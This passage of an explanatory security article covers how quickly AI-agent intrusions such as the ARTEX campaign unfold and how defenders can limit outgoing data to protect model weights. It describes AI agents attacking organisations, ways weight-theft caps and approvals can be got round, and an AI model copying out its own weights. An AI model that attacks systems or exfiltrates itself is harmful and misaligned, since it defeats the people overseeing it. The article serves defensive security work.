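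Eye Security, whose work Lahousse describes, found that the standard web response for "forbidden" made ARTEX more likely to keep attacking. The company's researchers also found a Chinese phrase in the program that makes the agent give up on a target. When they set a customer's firewall to answer with that phrase, the attack traffic fell. This defence requires almost no resources but is unlikely to last, because attackers can edit the program, and by late November the company Infrawatch had already counted more than 130 variants.

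### How fast the attackers were

CrowdStrike's figures for breakout time have become the usual measure of attackers' speed. The 2025 average was 29 minutes. By that measure, DIVD detected the attack fast enough, ten minutes before the average intruder would have moved on, but it did not contain the attack until 58 average breakout times had passed.

To keep up with breakout times, CrowdStrike used to recommend the *1-10-60 rule*, which gives defenders one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and 60 to contain it, or 71 minutes in total. That is less than the 2021 average breakout time of 98 minutes, but more than twice the 2025 average. CrowdStrike now calls the metric outdated, and its own figures support this, since a company that took the full 71 minutes would meet the rule but be too late to keep an average intruder on one machine.

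Defenders who are too late to prevent a breakout can still limit the damage, because an intruder on a second machine may be far from its goal. Several investigations in 2026 measured more of the attack than the breakout.

The May 2026 intrusion that the cloud security company Sysdig investigated was among the fastest. Security Magazine reports that the attackers used stolen credentials to search the victim's Amazon cloud account and found a key in its secrets store. They used the key to log in to a gateway machine, then found a database behind it and copied its contents. All of this took less than an hour.

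@IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡*, a Japanese account of research by Google and the FBI, describes a campaign against companies in the United States and Europe. The attackers usually took about four hours to get from the first stolen account to deep access, but the fastest case took 15 minutes.

Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, describes a slower operation that lasted ten hours. The agents revised their plans as they went and, on the attacker's instructions, left the victim an 80-page audit of its security.

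| Case | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest breakout | Entry to second machine | 27 s |
| Fastest case in the ARTEX campaign | First account to deep access | 15 min |
| Average breakout, 2025 | Entry to second machine | 29 min |
| Intrusion of May 2026 | Whole attack, including data theft | under 1 h |
| Usual case in the ARTEX campaign | First account to deep access | about 4 h |
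| Operation with the 80-page audit | Whole operation | 10 h |
| DIVD's response | Entry to containment | about 28 h |

A defender who met the 1-10-60 rule would have interrupted the last two attacks in the table, and a defender as slow as DIVD would have interrupted none. But the cases are not a fair sample, because investigators publish their most striking ones and the companies that measure attackers' speed mostly sell faster defence. Mitiga's *Under 3 Minutes*, for example, uses the attack on Hugging Face to advertise a product with a mean response time of less than three minutes. Even if the figure is accurate, the product could still take hours to respond to a few attacks, which is long enough for any one of them to succeed.

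Microsoft found that in several cases a group it calls Storm-0940 had gained high-level access within three hours of its first attempt, and the FBI and the Cloud Security Alliance give similar figures. But Storm-0940's activity overlaps with the campaign that usually took four hours, so these figures may not be independent evidence that attackers have become faster.

The clearest measurement of what AI changes is the time between commands. Lahousse reports that in some of the intrusions Unit 42 studied, the median fell from 23.9 seconds to 1.4 when an agent took over from a human. At that pace, an agent could run about 800 commands in the 19 minutes before the DIVD intrusion was detected, compared with 48 at the human pace. A whole intrusion does not become 17 times faster, though, because agents waste many of their commands and still wait for files to copy and servers to answer.

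Automated attacks also leave traces because of their speed. While exploring one victim's cloud account, ARTEX performed 27 actions in 23 seconds, faster than any human could by hand. Google considers such traces a weakness of current attack tools but expects them to fade as the tools and their users improve. @IT adds that detecting an attack is different from preventing it, as DIVD's 19 hours illustrate.

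### The PHP flaws

A software flaw is a layer that is already broken, and a patch repairs it. Patching therefore has a response time too, which runs from when attackers can first use the flaw until each machine's owner installs the fix.

The PHP flaws became public on October 21, 2026, and the first attempts to exploit them came 19 minutes later. An organisation that waits for a person to read the announcement, test the patch and schedule a restart could not reliably have finished by then. Verizon, the telecommunications company, puts the median time to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit at 43 days, more than 3,000 times as long as those 19 minutes.

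Amazon saw an attempt even earlier, four days before the disclosure. Faster patching could not have helped anyone during those four days, because the public did not know there was anything to patch. The early attempt also means somebody may have had a working attack ready when the news broke, so the 19 minutes may measure how quickly attackers released a prepared tool rather than how quickly an AI model can write one from an announcement.

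An attempt also doesn't necessarily lead to a break-in. The first attempt anywhere comes much sooner than the first attempt on a particular server. Suppose attackers probe each server once every ten days on average, at random times. A server patched after 43 days then has about a 1 percent chance of not being probed before the patch, while one patched after a day has a 90 percent chance. If the probes come once an hour on average, the server patched after a day has practically no chance, and even one patched after ten minutes has a 15 percent risk of being probed first. How quickly servers need to be patched therefore depends on the volume of attacks, which AI makes easy to raise.

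According to Lahousse, the security company SOCRadar found that in November a criminal's AI agent attacked 19,979 installations of Metabase, a program for analysing company data, and took over 1,093 of them without using a zero-day. By the criminal's own accounts, the AI model cost about $27, or two and a half cents for each installation taken over. The agent failed against about 95 percent of the installations, but at that price a 5 percent success rate is enough for an attacker.

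#### The backlog from Project Glasswing

The 43 days begin only when a patch exists. Before that, someone has to find the flaw, check that it is real, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the other steps. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to find flaws before attackers do. By late May 2026, the project had found thousands of flaws, and developers had patched 97.

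The project was then about seven weeks old, so developers were fixing about 14 flaws a week. At that pace, 2,000 flaws would take nearly three years. The pace probably rose later, since the early weeks of such a project are spent largely on checking reports and contacting the right people. But the number of reports can rise as well, and many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers. In Faghani's simulation of this situation, faster discovery overwhelmed repair teams whose capacity stayed the same.

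An unpatched flaw does no harm while only its finders know about it. How long that lasts is uncertain. Aisle's tests suggested that smaller public models could find some of the same flaws, and an attacker using one would not have to write patches.

Publishing a patch shows attackers what was wrong, and Mythos Preview can already exploit many known flaws. Each patch therefore starts a race between attackers and everyone who hasn't installed it yet. A developer who releases 50 fixes in one update starts one race instead of 50, but users stay exposed to the flaws fixed first until the rest are fixed.

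### Pre-approved containment

The simplest way to save time on decisions is to make them in advance. Tim Burke, who runs an IT services company, told Infosecurity Magazine that organisations should decide beforehand who may isolate systems and restrict accounts, and should use the first hour of an incident to take those steps. At DIVD, a standing rule to disconnect the support server after a serious alarm could have removed most of the 19 hours. If the alarm had been false, DIVD would have gone a few hours without support tickets.

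Other systems are harder to cut off because false alarms do more harm there, so such a rule needs either strong evidence or an action that is easy to undo. For example, Microsoft counted up to 2,900 failed logins a minute in one campaign, more than any group of forgetful employees would produce. But automatically blocking the sending address would not have ended such a campaign, because ARTEX can switch addresses. Temporarily requiring a second proof of identity for all logins would work better and would delay honest users by only a few seconds.

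Pre-approval also does little against an attack that finishes before the alarm. In the DIVD intrusion, the attackers had full control of the server within seconds, so even an immediate response after 19 minutes might have come too late to protect its data.

Limits that apply all the time do not have this problem. In one case that @IT describes, ARTEX used a company's own notification system to send test emails to more than 1,300 employees. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, recommends capping how many messages such systems can send. With a cap of 50 an hour, the same mailing would have taken 26 hours, nearly as long as DIVD's whole response. A faster agent could not shorten that delay. However, the company would have to raise the cap whenever it needed to alert everyone, and an attacker could wait for that to happen or persuade someone to raise it.

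### Automatic updates

Software that installs its own patches can shorten the delay between disclosure and patching from 43 days to one. For a flaw like those in PHP, which someone tried to exploit four days before disclosure, this would reduce the total exposure from 47 days to five. It would not shorten the four days before disclosure, when attackers have the least competition and defenders know the least.

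Checking for updates more often helps up to a point. A server that checks every hour receives a patch half an hour after its release on average, which is still later than the first attempts against PHP. Checking every minute would be technically easy. The main obstacle is that faulty updates would also spread faster. In July 2024, a faulty automatic update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Developers usually guard against this by updating a small share of machines first and waiting for complaints, but waiting brings back the delay that automatic updates are meant to remove.

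Automatic updates also mean that attackers who break into a supplier could send malicious code to all its customers at once. The FBI's warning about ARTEX includes a related case, in which attackers compromised the backup service ConnectWise Cloud Backup and then tried to log in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

Keeping software up to date can protect against flaws that nobody has discovered yet. Help Net Security reports that attackers could not exploit the first Zammad flaw in versions 7.0.0 to 7.1.3, because those versions run in a different environment. So DIVD was presumably running an older version. Neither flaw had a patch when DIVD published its warning, so it advised users to move to version 7 or take Zammad offline. Version 7 still had the second flaw, but an outsider would have needed another way in to reach it.

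### Default denial

*Default denial* means refusing every connection and action that nobody has specifically allowed. For example, an administration page might accept visitors only from two known addresses, or a support server might be unable to contact the payroll system. As with any hard barrier, the defender's response time does not matter as long as the rule holds.

Evidence in its favour comes from the same criminal who attacked the Metabase installations. According to the Hungarian news report *Egy amatőr hacker 1,2 millió belga lakos adatait lopta el AI segítségével* (444, 2026), he had little technical skill and used an AI assistant to steal data on residents of 82 Flemish municipalities with 1.2 million inhabitants. A supplier had stored the data unencrypted on a poorly protected server, without separating one customer's data from another's. He also targeted more than fifty organisations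 in Belgium, France and Switzerland, including banks and insurers. Investigators found that those with a second login step, limits on which addresses could connect, and checks on the server itself had repelled him.

Eye Security similarly concluded from its experience that AI agents in general work around missing or weak protections but do not break the ones that are in place. This is too optimistic as a general rule. The DIVD attackers used two unknown flaws, and Switzerland's cyber security agency said that every agent attack it knew about had succeeded. The Swiss reports probably overstate how often agents succeed, since organisations rarely report failed attacks. Eye Security's experience and the Swiss reports are compatible if most agents in use in late 2026 relied on known weaknesses and a minority had better methods.

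Default denial still has to permit some traffic. A support desk must accept messages from strangers, and a flaw in the program that reads them lets an attacker in, much as OpenAI's agents got out through a permitted service in July. Broad rules are also weaker than narrow ones. A rule that admits only Dutch and Belgian addresses would not stop ARTEX, which according to Eye Security can send its traffic through home routers in both countries. Exceptions that employees request and nobody later removes give attackers more ways in.

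When a service has to stay open, default denial belongs in the network behind it. DIVD had divided its network into segments, and it credits this segmentation and its staff's work after detection with keeping the attackers out of its deeper systems. If that is right, the segmentation held for many hours before anyone responded, against agents that could try thousands of commands an hour. The agents' sloppiness may have helped. A week after the attack, DIVD had found further signs of compromise and said that it would "assume breach" until it could prove otherwise.

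## Limits on outgoing data to protect AI model weights

The agents that broke into DIVD controlled a server within seconds, and nobody began to respond for about 19 hours. AI companies have to plan for similar intruders because model weights are large files that thieves want and that the companies cannot get back after a theft. One defence assumes that the intruder is already inside and slows the theft by limiting how much data can leave each second, using the capacity of the network cable and a data quota.

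### The file and the time it takes to leave

*Model weights* are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They determine how it answers, so anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the report on which most later efforts build, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and can run the model without the maker's filters or monitoring, for less than a cent per thousand words by RAND's estimate. A company cannot cancel stolen weights the way Hugging Face cancelled stolen keys. RAND knew of one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently.

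The size of the weights helps the defender. A list of a million customers, at 100 bytes each, takes up 100 megabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up a terabyte or more. With outgoing data capped at 100 kilobytes a second, an attacker could copy out the customer list in about 17 minutes but would need about 116 days to copy out a terabyte.

The table compares this capped link with a layer of friction that would also take one human expert 116 days to get through.

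| Attacker | Layer of friction | Capped link |
|---|---|---|
| One human expert | 116 days | 116 days |
| One attacker ten times faster | 11.6 days | 116 days |
| Ten attackers dividing the work | 11.6 days at best | 116 days |
| One expert who compresses the file fourfold | 116 days | 29 days |

Ten attackers sharing the capped link finish no sooner than one would, because each gets only a tenth of its capacity. If legitimate traffic fills nine-tenths of the link, a thief who uses only the remainder needs more than three years to steal the weights. Taking more would slow the service for customers, and somebody would probably notice.

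Thieves can compress the weights so that they take less time to send out. RAND advises companies to assume that thieves need only four bits for each number, because models still work reasonably well at that precision. For a company that stores 16 bits per number, this is the fourfold compression in the table. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small open model about 16-fold with little loss, so a cap on outgoing data may delay theft by far less than the file size suggests.

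How much it helps to slow a transfer depends on how quickly the defender detects it. If a security team needs ten days on average to notice the theft, Lohn's delay equation gives the thief about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finishing a 116-day transfer unnoticed. The chance is about 6 percent for a 29-day transfer and 50 percent for a one-week transfer.

### RAND's security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their money, staff, expertise, infrastructure and existing access, and defines a security level (SL) to match each class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND's recommendations draw on interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights.

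| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers | Limit on outgoing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | No number given | None |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | No number given | None |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 | 1% of the weights a year, as one option for staff access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 4 | 5% a year over all connections, set by hardware |
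| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | As SL4, plus a completely isolated network |

The percentages are examples, and RAND wants more research before anyone settles on exact figures. The SL4 limit is looser, probably because it covers every connection, including those that serve customers.

Layers of defence count as independent only if each should hold even when all the others have failed. Testers attack each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system's security. A cap on outgoing data that is built into a cable fits this definition well because it does not rely on any password or program. An attacker can remove a software cap by taking over the machine that enforces it.

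At SL5, weights not in production use stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this level, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts disagreed widely about the top two levels. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

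A weakly superhuman attacker does not match any of the five classes well. Many copies of an AI system might supply the labour of a large state hacking team at low cost, but they would lack the state's agents, wiretaps and ability to send someone into a building. They might rank near the top of the scale at attacking software but near the bottom at getting through a locked door. This makes measures that depend on hardware more attractive than the classes alone suggest.

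### What a tight cap costs

A limit of 100 kilobytes a second is loose by RAND's standard. Over a year it lets out about three terabytes, which is 63 times the 5 percent that RAND suggests for a one-terabyte model at SL4. RAND also recommends assuming that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth the size of the file, and lowering the cap accordingly.

The next table shows how tighter caps affect thieves and customers. It assumes that each customer reads 5,000 words a day, at six bytes a word, and that use is spread evenly over the day.

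| Cap | Time to take 1 TB | Time to take a tenth of it | Customers served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 12 days | 288,000 |
| 5% of the file a year | 20 years | 2 years | 4,600 |
| 5% of a tenth of the file a year | 200 years | 20 years | 460 |

The tightest cap makes theft pointless, since the model would be obsolete long before a thief had copied all of it, but it limits the company to 460 customers. A public service with 100 million such customers has to send out 35 megabytes a second, and at that rate a thief could take a terabyte in eight hours. The company could spread those customers over 350 sites, each with its own copy of the weights and its own cap of 100 kilobytes a second. A thief inside one site would then need 116 days. But if one flaw gave a thief access to all 350 sites, the thief could take a different part of the weights from each, and the theft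 would again take eight hours.

RAND reports a "heated debate" among experts over limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly free of harm to legitimate use, while others considered them ineffective and severely harmful. Each view is reasonable for some services. A few hundred researchers who exchange text with a model would hardly notice a cap of 100 kilobytes a second, but a service that sends one-megabyte pictures could send only one every ten seconds.

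Compressing answers before they leave makes a cap on outgoing data less restrictive for customers. If every answer shrinks tenfold, the same cap serves ten times as many customers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that text is extremely compressible and weights are generally less so, which lets defenders set stricter caps. The paper also suggests keeping the most capable model behind the strictest cap, where it answers short questions from a weaker model outside, and the weaker model then writes the full text for the customer. A thief can compress the weights too, so the benefit depends on how much further text shrinks than weights do.

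### Anthropic's limits and the work towards SL5

Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as preliminary and more experimental than the other measures introduced with them. Anthropic did not disclose the permitted rate. It expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had otherwise badly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. So the limits were meant to delay an attacker while unusual traffic raised an alarm and security systems then blocked it.

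To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, and it says this improved its detection and response. It also saw the limits as preparation in case it eventually had to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

Anthropic intended the protections to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and untargeted state attacks, but not states that specifically target the company. This goal roughly matches RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3).

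The SL5 Task Force has worked on the highest level since March 2025. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it includes national security officials and decision-makers from AI companies, chip makers and data centre operators. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by the RAND report's lead author, proposes a national programme with the same goal. One reason it gives is that AI models will increasingly help attackers who have few resources.

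*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out the task force's first draft in March 2026. The goal is that by 2028 or 2029, companies will be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. The standard is meant to defend against an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to a billion dollars. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

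In Thiergart and colleagues' design, the weights stay in an *enclave*, a separate network within a single building. The enclave is part of a larger network with no outside connections. Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave. This limit is meant to prevent theft even if nobody detects the attempt, so it has to be far tighter than a cap that only gives guards time to respond. Each company would set the exact figure.

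This is easier for the companies Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, which use their best models mainly for their own AI research and have fewer customers to serve. Even so, the design works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, and they state that a company needs other protections if the weights are not. Their suggestions for reducing this output include sending out only the model's answers while its intermediate reasoning stays inside the enclave, and having the model send out short plans for experiments that weaker models then carry out.

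Limits on outgoing data make it much harder to train one model across several buildings. If two sites had to exchange a terabyte of updates every day, they would need 116 times the capacity of the 100-kilobyte-per-second link. The draft requires people to carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted storage devices, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make such training infeasible. They list this as an open question, along with whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

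The draft also treats an AI model that tries to copy its own weights out as a kind of insider. It contains no measures specifically against such a model yet, but the cap would slow the transfer as much as it would for any other attacker.

### How the delay can be lost

A cap on outgoing data protects only the link it is applied to. The talk *Security*, published by FAR.AI, mentioned in 2025 that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops. A limit at the data centre does not protect those copies. RAND therefore recommends keeping weights in a few central places, and warns that strong defences against one category of attack do not make up for a gap in another.

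Physical theft avoids the cap altogether, since a terabyte storage device fits in a pocket. Tight caps add to this risk because they force the company to carry storage devices by hand for its own large transfers. Protecting weights from physical theft is much like protecting uranium, and the task force's draft borrows from US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. It requires controlled entrances and forbids anyone to be alone with the equipment.

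Insiders may have permission to make copies. At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights and would require several people, including a senior executive, to approve each copy. The experts disagreed strongly about how few people should have access. In 2025, Anthropic put "sophisticated insiders" out of scope, meaning it did not claim to be safe against them. Its definition covers every employee who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic still restricts these employees by requiring a second person to approve access.

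Individual quotas can together allow more data out than intended. In one of its SL3 examples, RAND suggests giving each approved researcher one gigabyte of output a month, with a limit of 50 accounts. An intruder who controlled all 50 could take 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of a one-terabyte model, although the stated goal is less than 1 percent. If a tenth of the file is enough, the intruder would have it in two months. The example also needs a limit on total output across all accounts.

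Thieves may also need only part of the file, or none of it. They can try to train an imitation on the model's ordinary answers, which the cap lets through by design. Some of the know-how behind AI systems, the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), is also small enough to leak in a brief conversation or through a glance at a screen.

RAND acknowledges that limits on outgoing data may stop being workable if much smaller models become dangerous. A thief could move a ten-gigabyte model through the 100-kilobyte-per-second link in 28 hours, about as long as DIVD took to contain its intruders.

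Finally, slowing a theft helps only if the defender stops it before it finishes. If a 100-kilobyte cap protected a one-terabyte file, a defender as slow as DIVD would lose 1 percent of the file before stopping the thief, and one as slow as Hugging Face would lose 2 percent. But RAND notes that the most persistent attackers usually go undetected for years, and they would need only 116 days to take the whole file. To stop them, the company has to detect them sooner or accept a cap as tight as the task force wants.

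### Lock-outs, approvals and waiting periods

Lohn considers the ability to slow things down one of the few advantages defenders have in a contest of speed. Defenders can slow many actions besides sending data, but this also makes legitimate users wait.

A login page can slow down password guessing without locking the account by waiting one second after the first wrong password and doubling the wait after each further mistake. A user who mistypes three times waits seven seconds in total. Twenty wrong guesses take 12 days, and thirty take 34 years, however fast the attacker is. As with a complete lock-out, an attacker can enter wrong passwords on purpose to keep the account's owner waiting.

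Human approval adds a person's judgement as well as delay. Anthropic requires employees who need access to the weights to identify themselves with a physical key, give a reason and get temporary permission from a second person. At SL3, RAND would have security staff review every sensitive action before it takes effect, and accepts that this may cause a significant delay.

Approval works best when requests are few. A person who receives 200 a day and spends two minutes on each needs almost seven hours, and will probably start approving them unread. A fast attacker can create that many requests on purpose. A second approver helps only if both people check each request.

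A company can also wait to install new software packages until they have been public for some time, so that others can find any malicious code first. If researchers take two days on average to find it, and discovery is equally likely at every moment, a company that waits a week installs about 3 percent of the malicious packages it would otherwise have accepted. Waiting helps only if somebody examines the packages during that week.

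Waiting a week to install all new software delays useful software, including security fixes. At SL3, RAND wants critical security updates installed on employees' devices within two days, so the company has to exempt urgent fixes, such as those for the PHP flaws, from the wait. An attacker who has broken into a supplier can exploit this exemption by labelling malicious code as an urgent fix.

Time locks on payments work the same way. If a bank holds the first payment to any new recipient for 24 hours and tells the account's owner, a thief with the right password has to wait a day, during which the owner can object. The delay is a nuisance for someone who has to pay a deposit on a flat the same day. The safeguard also fails if the thief controls the phone or mailbox that receives the warning.

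Many of these drawbacks shrink if defenders slow down only rare actions. If a business makes 1,000 payments a month and 20 go to new recipients, delaying only those 20 affects 2 percent of its payments. An AI company sends out text all day but seldom needs another full copy of its weights, so even a week's wait for each copy would cause little disruption. This helps less with wrong passwords, which are common, and with training across several buildings, where large transfers are routine.

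Attackers can respond by splitting a rare action into common ones. If a bank delays only payments above $10,000, a thief can send 50 payments of $9,000. The bank then also needs to limit the daily total, just as the researchers' quotas need a limit on their sum.

If an administrator can raise the cap on outgoing data from a desk in one minute, a thief with the administrator's account can do the same instead of waiting 116 days. Limits are rarely changed, so requiring a two-day wait and a second approval for any increase would rarely inconvenience anyone. If the cap is built into the cable, somebody has to enter the building and replace the cable to raise it.
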